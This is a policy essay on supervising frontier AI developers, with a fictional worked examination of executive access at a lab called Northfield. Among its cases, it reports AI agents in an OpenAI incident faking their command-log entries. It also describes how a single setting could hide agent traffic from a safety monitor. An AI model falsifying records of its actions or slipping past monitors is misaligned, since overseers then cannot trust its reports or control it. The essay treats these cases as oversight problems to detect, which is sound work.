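Banks admit examiners and nuclear plants admit inspectors because they need a charter or license to operate. AI developers need neither, so Congress would have to create a comparable requirement. Wills suggests a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. If the law applied only to training, though, it would not cover an officer who copies a finished model. Supervisors' right of access would have to last as long as the company holds a frontier model, and cover its research clusters, its subsidiaries and the cloud companies that rent it computers.

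Developers can also move out of a supervisor's reach. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on controlling frontier AI, notes that bank supervision breaks down at borders, and that a laboratory facing a costly halt to its work can restructure or move the work beyond a contract's reach. A US statute would bind a company with American offices and customers more firmly than a contract does, but it wouldn't bind one that left the US entirely. The paper proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business.

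Examinations must not lead to model weights leaking, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would be one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Examiners can usually find out who is able to copy the weights by checking permissions and logs, without holding a copy themselves, and they can test the model on the developer's own computers.

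The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let frontier developers require their yearly auditors to work on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking. A licensed assessor would also examine the largest developers, and any limits on that assessor would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets. Without such a condition, a company could cite security to justify showing very little.

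Bank examiners can choose their subjects well partly because they have learned where to look from thousands of bank failures. Nobody has such a record for frontier AI, so examiners would need a steady supply of information before they could choose sensibly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would provide some of it. Developers would report every quarter on how far AI has taken over their own research, including the share of computing that goes to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that people check. They would also have to report any major change within four business days.

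*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how lenders check their algorithms for discrimination, finds that examinations can shape what companies do every day, but that what supervisors use their discretion for may change with each administration. Congress could limit these changes by copying the baseline program at nuclear plants, so that examiners cover a fixed list of subjects each year and choose any others themselves. Senior staff's access belongs on the fixed list, because an examiner under pressure would probably drop it first.

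### Standing teams, surprise checks and samples

A standing team is worth its cost when there are few companies and a failure at any of them would do great damage. Frontier AI fits this description better than banking does. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. In a fictional account by ARI, a developer called Unicorn AI gets a permanent team of 10 to 12. The team's leader would notice that an internal test that used to take six weeks now takes two, and would ask why. An examiner who came once a year would probably miss the change.

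Developers can easily afford such teams. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer. At that rate, twelve examiners at each of five developers would cost $60 million a year in pay, or $12 million per developer. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so its team would cost less than 0.4% of its average yearly AI spending.

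Finding sixty such people is harder, since the developers want to hire them too. Rotating them would also be awkward with only four other companies to move them to. ARI suggests running the examinations through an institution with special hiring and pay powers, such as a national laboratory. In its fictional account, specialists in subjects such as cyberattacks also travel between developers, which lets them compare companies in a way the resident team can't. The NRC's engineering teams similarly travel between plants.

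Surprise visits work at a nuclear plant because inspectors can see the pumps and valves. In an AI laboratory they would mostly see people typing, so the nearest equivalent is an unannounced search of the logs. Examiners would need read-only access at any hour, through accounts that the company's administrators can't watch. Someone outside the company, perhaps an inspector general, should record those searches so that examiners can't browse for other purposes. An on-site office would still be useful, mainly because employees are more likely to confide in people they know.

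An examiner who samples a company's work needs a list that the company can't shorten. The PCAOB has one for audit firms, because public companies' filings name their auditors. An AI developer's logins, training runs and copies of weights may appear only in its own records. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. Congress could require developers to send log entries, as they occur, to storage that an outsider controls. A cloud company's billing records would provide another partial check.

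The small number of people involved makes examination easier. If twelve administrators can reach Northfield's research cluster, an examiner can test all twelve accounts. But AI agents may take millions of actions on the same cluster, and the examiner would have to check those through sampling and automated searches.

### Grades, deadlines and personal penalties

NRC inspectors can give a finding a color rating because engineers have an accepted way to estimate the chance of core damage, but AI evaluators have no such measure. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that models become too capable for the standard tests, that the uncertainty in results goes unreported, and that a certificate soon loses its value when the system keeps changing.

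The FRONTIER Act would have assessors judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $5 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible disaster would cost $1 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 calculates an expected loss of $100 million and passes the model. Another who puts the chance at 1 in 100 calculates an expected loss of $10 billion and fails the model. Neither could easily prove the other wrong with today's methods.

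Grades would work better for the company's conduct than for the model's danger, because an examiner can establish whether an administrator can edit the only log, or whether an emergency login went unreviewed for ninety days. A supervisor could start by grading such weaknesses and give a written judgment of the model's danger, with reasons.

Deadlines would have to be shorter than at banks. In ARI's fictional account, government testers get further with Unicorn's model on hacking tasks than the company's own testers did, and past a threshold in its safety framework. The lead examiner sends a letter, and the company has seven days to reply with a plan. Meanwhile it stops using the model internally, as its published framework requires. Because some companies might not keep such promises, a supervisor also needs something like the NRC's Action Matrix, which sets out beforehand what follows from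 unresolved problems. The supervisor might send a specialist team after one missed deadline and halt the affected work after two.

Bank officers fear a ban from banking because it generally applies at every insured bank and the duties it enforces are well established. AI executives owe a regulator no comparable duties, and the new proposals mostly focus on people below them. ARI would make each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework. Thomas suggests that safety officers who approve certain tests could need a license. Either proposal might help an honest safety officer resist pressure, but neither would cover the executive who applied it.

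The NRC's rule on deliberate misconduct would be easier to apply to AI developers, because knowingly misleading an examiner is wrong no matter how dangerous the model is. Congress would need to extend the rule to outside directors and parent companies. Congress should also give the accused a prompt hearing before a judge whom the supervisor can't dismiss, because an official could otherwise threaten to ban an executive who refused a favor.

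### Fees and the inspection of private auditors

The OCC can rely on fees because more than a thousand institutions pay them, so losing one matters little. If five developers funded a supervisor equally, a single departure would cut its budget by a fifth. Thomas would instead charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The charge would therefore also cover foreign models run on US computers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum, so that nobody could underfund the supervisor or let it grow without limit.

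ARI proposes that developers pay private verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, with a cap on the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer. The cap would be hard to set in such a small market. A verifier that earned equal fees from five developers would get 20% of its income from each, so a cap below 20% would force it to find other work. Other work might make the verifier more independent, but could take years to find. The FRONTIER Act's fees would pay only for a registry of large developers.

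PCAOB inspectors can judge an auditor's work because auditors follow common standards and have to keep their workpapers. AI evaluators have few common standards, so a similar body for AI would first have to write some, including rules on which records evaluators must keep. With only a handful of audits a year, its inspectors couldn't learn much from comparing files alone. They would also need the power to check an auditor's client directly, which the PCAOB lacks.

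ARI would have government examiners permanently carry out a share of the examinations in every risk area. If two examinations of the same developer differed markedly, the regulator would investigate. Like the repeat readings in Gujarat, comparing examinations should work well for repeatable tests, but not for detecting an altered log.

### How much to leave to officials

Wills would give supervisors the most discretion. They would begin by collecting regular reports, attending some internal meetings and spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. This discretion suits a field in which nobody yet knows what detailed rules should contain, though companies may not be able to predict what their supervisors will object to.

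Supporters of continuous supervision would also assign each developer a dedicated team to monitor it at all times. They argue that the most serious dangers may come from internal use between releases, which a test of the next product would not reveal. They consider the flow of information more important than a permanent on-site presence, and would send examiners on-site mainly for detailed work on model weights.

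ARI leaves less to the individual supervisor. The government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and could never lower the level of safety they require. Examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the standards. ARI would never delegate the judgment about whether the framework meets the standards, so a developer couldn't pass by promising little, which it could do under Illinois's audit rule.

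Private verifiers could take over some of the work on whether developers follow their frameworks. ARI describes three phases:

1. Government examiners do everything.
2. In each risk area, the government and an accredited independent verification organization (IVO) both examine the developer, which picks the IVO.
3. Two IVOs examine it, one picked by the developer and one by the government.

The regulator could move a risk area to the next phase only after certifying that enough qualified verifiers exist, and some government examinations would continue even in the third phase. If the market for verifiers never develops, the government would continue doing the examinations itself. The plan is most fragile at the start, because the first phase needs a full staff of government experts immediately.

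### An industry body with a government supervisor

Others would avoid the government's hiring problem with a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that stockbrokers must join and pay for. It writes and enforces their rules, and the SEC supervises it. Thomas writes that Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both back a version for AI. In July 2026 the White House was reviewing another version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under Google's version, developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, and submission would be voluntary at first.

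In Thomas's design, examiners would audit a developer's practices, from the selection of training data to the monitoring of released models. Models would also need to pass safety tests, including models for internal use. On the board, independent governors would outnumber those from industry by two or three. Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give an ordinary agency the same money and freedom, but doubts that it would let civil servants earn $1 million. Another advantage is that the President couldn't dismiss the board, although the supervising agency, which would answer to the President, would still approve the body's rules and budget.

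The Council on Foreign Relations writers accept that such a body could be reasonable, but compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies that bond issuers paid before the 2008 crisis. They worry that public governors may gradually acquire interests in the industry. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but would use only money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining what counts as safe.

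Thomas expects developers to support enforcement because they want their rivals examined. That is plausible for a safety test that one company finds easy and another finds expensive, but much less plausible for an examination of chief executives' access, because every member's own chief executive would be subject to it.

### The case for hired auditors under public inspection

The FRONTIER Act would make hired auditors the main check on frontier AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

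The bill's heavier duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

| Revenue above | AI spending of at least | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether the developer follows its own framework |
| $5 billion | $10 billion | The same audit, and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO of whether its safeguards are adequate |

The top tier probably includes about five companies. Each would hire its own IVO, whose work would have to cover internal use of models. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to a new under secretary of commerce and the developer at the same time, so executives couldn't hold it back. The IVO could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a sufficient fix. It would therefore have a good reason to put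 its warnings in writing.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days provisionally and up to 90 days under a final order, renewable only after a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

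The advantages of this approach are that developers pay for it and the government needs far fewer of its own experts. It could also start sooner, since METR and others already do similar work and the bill lets an IVO hire specialists for parts of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues see private auditors as a way to avoid depending entirely on governments for technical skill, capacity and speed. They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, which suits a changing system better than a yearly certificate.

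The government would also see less, because an official who reads an IVO's report learns what is wrong with Northfield's controls but can't search the logs of its unreleased models. This limit is a serious advantage after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Public inspection may also make hired auditors stricter, as the studies of PCAOB inspections suggest.

A large accounting firm has hundreds of clients and can survive losing one, while an IVO may have only two or three. The FRONTIER Act bars financial ties between developers and their yearly auditors and requires IVOs to be independent of the industry, but developers would still choose and pay both. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO idea and takes no corporate donations, backs the bill. *Who Can Say No?* warns that oversight has fixed costs, which the largest laboratories can absorb most easily.

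The bill would also stop states from adding duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. Its sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would save money by following one set of rules, but if the federal regime were lenient, there would be no tougher state examiner to expose it. ARI would keep state laws that go further than the federal standard.

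### Who can widen the scope, and whether it reaches the leaders

Suppose an evaluator comes to Northfield to test whether a new model can hack into other companies. She notices that a week of logs unrelated to her test is missing from the research cluster, and that the chief technology officer was one of three people who could have deleted them.

| Design | Who could pursue the missing week? | Is leaders' conduct within the remit? |
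|---|---|---|
| Wills | The supervisor, which can request more records and interview staff at any level | Not named, but nothing excludes it |
| ARI | The standing team, or a special examination that the regulator orders | Partly, through how leaders use models |
| Thomas | The industry body's examiners, or the agency above it | Only as far as the body's rules cover it |
| FRONTIER Act | The IVO, if it needs the logs to assess catastrophic risk | Partly, through governance and internal use |
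| Brundage and colleagues | The auditor, as far as its access allows | Partly, through misuse, model theft and safety decisions |

The supervisor Wills describes has the clearest authority to continue. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when problems emerge, but unless a law guarantees access, Northfield could refuse to provide the logs. The FRONTIER Act would give the IVO a legal right to the records and staff it reasonably needs, and the IVO would have to report any important limit on its work. The Commerce Department would learn about the missing week from that report, but the bill gives the department no right to send its own examiners.

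Some of the bill's definitions would help a senior insider. One kind of catastrophic risk involves cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight", so an attack that an executive personally directed might not count. A separate clause does cover help with building cyberweapons. Access to weights is a reportable incident only if it is "unauthorized", and a chief technology officer may be the one who authorizes it. The bill would let employees report incidents to the government confidentially, but it has no protection for whistleblowers.

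ARI's rules would apply to models "regardless of who is using them", which includes executives, and the blueprint would protect whistleblowers by law. Its five risk areas are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting outside human control. Using an unreleased model to hack a competitor would fall under cyberattacks. But if an executive quietly copied the weights and deleted the log, that might not fall under any of the five areas until somebody used the copy.

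Congress could close much of this gap by stating that the remit covers what officers, directors and owners do with models, weights and logs, and that nobody inside the company can exempt themselves. The evaluator at Northfield could then ask about the missing week without first having to show that it involved hacking.

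## A worked examination of senior staff access at an AI developer

Suppose the evaluator at Northfield reports the missing week of logs to a public supervisor, and that Congress has given this supervisor a bank examiner's right of access and a remit that covers officers and directors. The supervisor sends four examiners for ten weeks. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year each, their pay totals about $770,000. The case and its figures are fictional, but most of the methods come from published guidance for auditors and bank examiners.

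### The question and the order

The examiners ask whether any senior person could use Northfield's strongest internal model between July 1 and September 30 without a complete record and an independent review. They define "senior person" as any officer, director, owner or administrator, and anyone acting for them, including an assistant or an AI agent. A review is independent only if the reviewer doesn't report to the person under review. A privileged session is one in which the user can switch off the model's safety filters, copy its weights or change its logs.

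The examiners could have reviewed Northfield's security in general. The narrower question of senior staff access is easier to answer, but they may overlook other weaknesses, such as a way in for outside hackers. If Northfield's lawyers are still disputing the definitions in the third week, or its staff keep offering tours of the customer service systems, the examination is at risk of failing.

The supervisor's order cites the statute, names the research cluster and forbids Northfield to delete any records. The supervisor sends it to the company's lawyers and independent directors at the same time, not through the chief technology officer, having collected records from Northfield's suppliers a few hours earlier. Acting without warning treats a possibly honest company as a suspect and will lose the supervisor some goodwill, but an insider with a week's warning could alter or delete the evidence.

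### Building a list that Northfield can't shorten

The examiners first need a list of every account that can open a privileged session, and then a list of every privileged session. Northfield names 12 administrators, but its identity system, which controls logins, lists 17 accounts with administrator powers. Twelve belong to the named administrators, four run automated jobs, and one is an emergency account that the chief technology officer shares with two other people.

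Northfield's administrators run the identity system, so the examiners compare it with records that other companies keep:

| Record | Who keeps it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | Northfield | Which account opened a session | Anything an administrator has deleted |
| Computing bills | The cloud company | Which machines ran, and when | Who used them |
| Building entry | The landlord | Who was in the office | Remote work |
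| Emergency password withdrawals | The supplier of the password safe | When someone took out the password | What that person did with it |

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, explains why the comparison has to start from the outside records. An auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find sales that a company left out of its books, for example, the auditor starts with shipping documents and looks for the matching sales entries. At Northfield, the examiners start with the computing bills and look for the matching logins.

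The identity system lists 1,974 privileged sessions. The cloud company's records show 31 further periods when the machines were running the model and nobody was logged in. Nine of these are hardware tests by the cloud company's technicians, and the other 22 are real sessions. The password safe's records add four more sessions, in which someone took out the emergency password and no login followed. The full list therefore has 2,000 sessions.

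Most of the gap has an innocent cause. GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026), which sets out how to audit computer controls in government, tells auditors to check the settings used to extract a list. The examiners check them and find that a Northfield engineer had filtered out one of the automated accounts, which explains 19 of the 26 missing sessions. Nobody can explain the other seven, four of which used the emergency password.

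Two examiners take three weeks to reconcile the records, partly because the companies' clocks differ by several minutes. A long list of gaps that everyone attributes to "timing differences" is a bad sign. A perfect match on the first attempt is also a bad sign, because it may mean that Northfield supplied both records.

The method would work less well if Northfield owned its computers, because no outside company would bill for their use. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's finding that AI developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power.

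### How many sessions to test

A program can check within minutes whether each session has an approval ticket, but it can't easily determine whether the approval is valid. The ticket may describe different work, or the person who signed it may report to the person who requested approval. A language model could read all 2,000 tickets, but the examiners would still have to check its judgments, as the investigators at OpenAI did. The examiners therefore plan to read some of the tickets themselves. At about two hours a session, reading them all would take 100 working weeks.

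Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 sessions lacked valid approval, which the examiners don't yet know. If they test a random sample, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of sessions, K the number without approval, n the size of the sample, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that the whole sample is clean. The first session drawn is clean with a chance of 1,960 in 2,000. If it is, the second is clean with a chance of 1,959 in 1,999, because the examiners don't put the first one back. Multiplying 60 such fractions gives 0.29, so a sample of 60 finds at least one unapproved session about 71% of the time.

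| Unapproved sessions | Sample of 60 | Sample of 150 | Sample of 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 2,000 | 71% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 2 of 2,000 | 6% | 14% | 28% |
| Any number, in a system outside the scope | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows what would have happened if Northfield's managers had limited the examination to customer service, as they did for its SOC 2 report, a limit that no sample size could make up for.

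Bank examiners use a similar calculation. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) has them choose the highest error rate they would tolerate and how confident they want to be that the true rate is lower. For 95% confidence, they need a random sample of 59 with no errors if they would tolerate a 5% error rate, or 299 if they would tolerate only 1%. The formula assumes a very large population, which makes little difference here.

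A 5% tolerance may be reasonable for missing signatures on loan files. At Northfield it would allow up to 100 unapproved sessions out of 2,000, and an executive needs only one to copy a model. If two sessions were unapproved, the examiners would have to test 1,553 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

They therefore don't rely on random sampling for the sessions that matter most. The PCAOB standard tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting the risk of sampling. The OCC illustrates the same idea with an invented portfolio of 100 loans. Its examiners test all four loans in the two riskiest groups and 20 of the other 96. All four of the riskiest loans turn out to be misclassified, compared with one of the 20 others tested.

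At Northfield, executives opened 60 of the sessions, and another 30 were opened through the emergency account. The examiners test all 90, then draw 150 at random from the remaining 1,910. Testing the 240 sessions takes 12 working weeks, more than any other part of the examination. Dropping the random sample would save time, but the examiners would then know nothing about how ordinary administrators behave.

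The examiners freeze the records, then draw the sample on their own computer. The OCC doesn't let examiners change the tolerance or the confidence level once they have picked the items, so that they can't adjust the test to fit the result. If someone at Northfield edits a batch of old tickets the night before the examiners ask for them, the selection has probably leaked, as one did at KPMG.

### Tracing approvals and changes to the logs

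For each session, the examiners compare what the person asked for, what the approver allowed, what rights the account received and what the person did. Like the tests for management override in AS 2401, this comparison doesn't depend on whether the executives seem honest.

GAO used this method at the Treasury bureau that processes payments for most federal agencies. GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) examined the access of two employees on a team set up under the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House initiative. GAO compared request tickets with the accounts, their privileges and the logs. It found that the bureau had mistakenly given one employee the ability to change data in a payment system, a mistake that an examiner who checked only for an approved ticket would have missed. Officials blamed confusion over a request that had switched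 several times between "read-only" and "read/write". GAO found no evidence that the employee had changed anything.

At Northfield, six of the 90 high-risk sessions lacked valid approval. Four were the unexplained emergency sessions, and in the other two the chief technology officer's deputy had approved the officer's request. Three of the 150 randomly chosen sessions also lacked valid approval. The examiners can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the 1,910 ordinary sessions, or roughly 95, lacked it. There were actually 40 unapproved sessions in total. The examiners have found nine of them and can't tell how many remain.

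The missing week affects another 11 sessions in the random sample. Their tickets survive, but the record of what the users did is gone. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who can't examine an item has to consider whether counting it as a failure would change the conclusion, and what the missing evidence implies about management's integrity. Counting all 11 as failures would raise the total from three to 14, so the examiners look for other evidence. The cloud company's storage records show that somebody deleted the week's logs through the emergency account.

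The examiners cannot tell from the records who did it, because the account is shared. Bank examiners following the FDIC's procedures look for this weakness by checking whether a bank gives each privileged user a separate ID for privileged work, forbids sharing, logs what these users do and regularly reviews their rights. Northfield reviewed its administrators' rights every quarter. For a quarterly check, GAO's manual suggests testing two of the year's four reviews. The examiners read all four, which takes a day, and find that none of the reviewers' lists included the emergency account.

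A gap in the records doesn't prove wrongdoing. In the OpenAI incident, as Charnock and colleagues recount, investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of resets and early terminations. A complete record can also be false, since agents in the same incident learned to fake the entries for their commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts.

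This stage goes wrong when examiners accept screenshots. They should run the searches themselves, even though learning Northfield's systems takes an extra week.

### Interviews without managers

The examiners interview the twelve administrators, the executives' assistants and two people who recently left. No manager or company lawyer attends, though employees may bring their own lawyers. Everyone gets the same questions: Has anyone asked you to log in for them, skip a ticket or turn off a log? The examiners interview the chief technology officer last so they can compare that officer's answers with everyone else's.

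One administrator says she twice opened the model in the evening and typed what the chief technology officer told her to. Her sessions had valid tickets for routine testing, so they would have passed the earlier checks. Building records put both of them in the office on those evenings, and the computing bills show heavy use. Under GAO's manual, inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence. The building and billing records support her account but do not prove what the officer asked for.

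GAO ran into the same problem at the Treasury. The other employee had no account and asked staff to open payment systems and show the data. The bureau couldn't list the systems this employee had seen, because "over the shoulder" access left no logs tied to the viewer. GAO tried to contact both employees after they had left but had received no reply when it published its report. Northfield's supervisor would need the power to question former employees under oath.

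The interviews take four working weeks, and some innocent people will feel accused. An employee with a grudge may also lie. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators can't see. If several administrators use the same unusual phrase, somebody has probably coached them.

The examiners also depart from normal banking practice. When OCC examiners notice a serious pattern, they may pause to let the bank's management confirm the facts and look for the cause, and they generally let the bank determine how far the problem extends. At Northfield, that would put the people under suspicion in charge of the investigation. The examiners still let Northfield correct factual errors, but only after the interviews, and they deal with an independent director.

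### Grading the findings

The answer to the examiners' question is that a senior person could use the model without a complete record or an independent review. They grade each finding on the FDIC's five-step scale:

| Finding | Grade | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Three people share an account that can delete logs | Critically deficient | Disable it within 24 hours |
| The chief technology officer's deputy approves the officer's sessions | Deficient | 14 days |
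| Staff sessions lack valid approval, at 3 of 150 tested | Less than satisfactory | 60 days |
| An automated account is missing from the list of sessions | Less than satisfactory | 30 days |

The grades depend on how much harm each weakness allows, so they require judgment and can be disputed. Counting controls would be simpler but could miss a serious weakness. At the Treasury bureau, GAO rated an area "substantially implemented" if the evidence satisfied at least two-thirds of its controls. Under such a rule, Northfield could earn a good rating with nine sound controls and one account that can delete the evidence for all of them. The examiners should worry if grades become more lenient between the draft and the final report without a written reason.

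GAO's manual distinguishes a deviation, in which a control didn't work as expected in one instance, from a deficiency, in which it can't be relied on to catch errors in time. Northfield argues that the missing approvals are only deviations because an AI monitor checks every session anyway. That could be a fair defense, but the manual requires auditors to test a compensating control like this before they accept it. METR found that changing a single setting at Anthropic could mislabel an agent's traffic so that the monitor was much less likely to see it. The examiners try something similar from the emergency account, and Northfield's monitor raises no alarm.

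### Retesting the fix

Northfield replaces the shared account with three personal ones and sends a copy of its logs to storage that the supervisor controls. Executives' sessions now need approval from someone who reports to the independent directors, so an executive who wants access at midnight may have to wait, and the company has to pay for another person on call.

The examiners wait a month so that there are enough new sessions to test. In one of the OCC's examples, examiners checking a bank's repairs count only loans made after the bank changed its controls, since older loans would not show whether the fix worked. Northfield has had 650 privileged sessions since the change, 30 of them by executives or through emergency access. The examiners test all 30 and a random 120 of the other 620. If 12 of the 620 still lacked approval, the examiners would have about a 93% chance of finding at least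 one.

The examiners also try to delete a log entry without notice, and check that the outside copy survives and that the alarm reaches someone other than an administrator. If emergency sessions have fallen to zero, they check the computing bills again, because people may have found another way to get access.

The retest takes nearly eight working weeks, which creates pressure to accept a letter from Northfield instead. The examination also needs to be quick, because one as long as GAO's work at the Treasury, which ran from March 2025 to April 2026, might end after Northfield had replaced the model.

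### What the examination cannot see

Someone who had already copied the model's weights before July could run them on computers that Northfield doesn't rent. No login, bill or building record would show this. The examiners could look for large transfers out of the cluster, but they would miss a copy that was transferred before the records began or carried out on a disk.

Comparing the records also assumes that the people who keep them don't collude. An administrator with a friend at the cloud company could get a session removed from both lists. More easily, two administrators could approve each other's requests with convincing tickets, and all their sessions would pass. A larger sample wouldn't help, since the PCAOB notes that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement, and that sampling generally doesn't suit controls that depend on separating duties. Rotating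 approvers would make collusion harder to sustain, though new approvers understand less of what they sign.

Spoken orders are even harder to detect. The examiners learned about the two evening sessions only because an administrator told them. If the chief executive had asked her during a walk and she had kept quiet, the examiners would have found two properly approved sessions. A legal right to report in private, with protection from dismissal, would probably help more than another month of testing.

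The supervisor has to word a good result carefully for the same reason. If every session had passed, the supervisor could have reported that all 90 high-risk sessions on the reconciled list had valid approval and, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of the others lacked it. That would not have established that no executive had misused the model.
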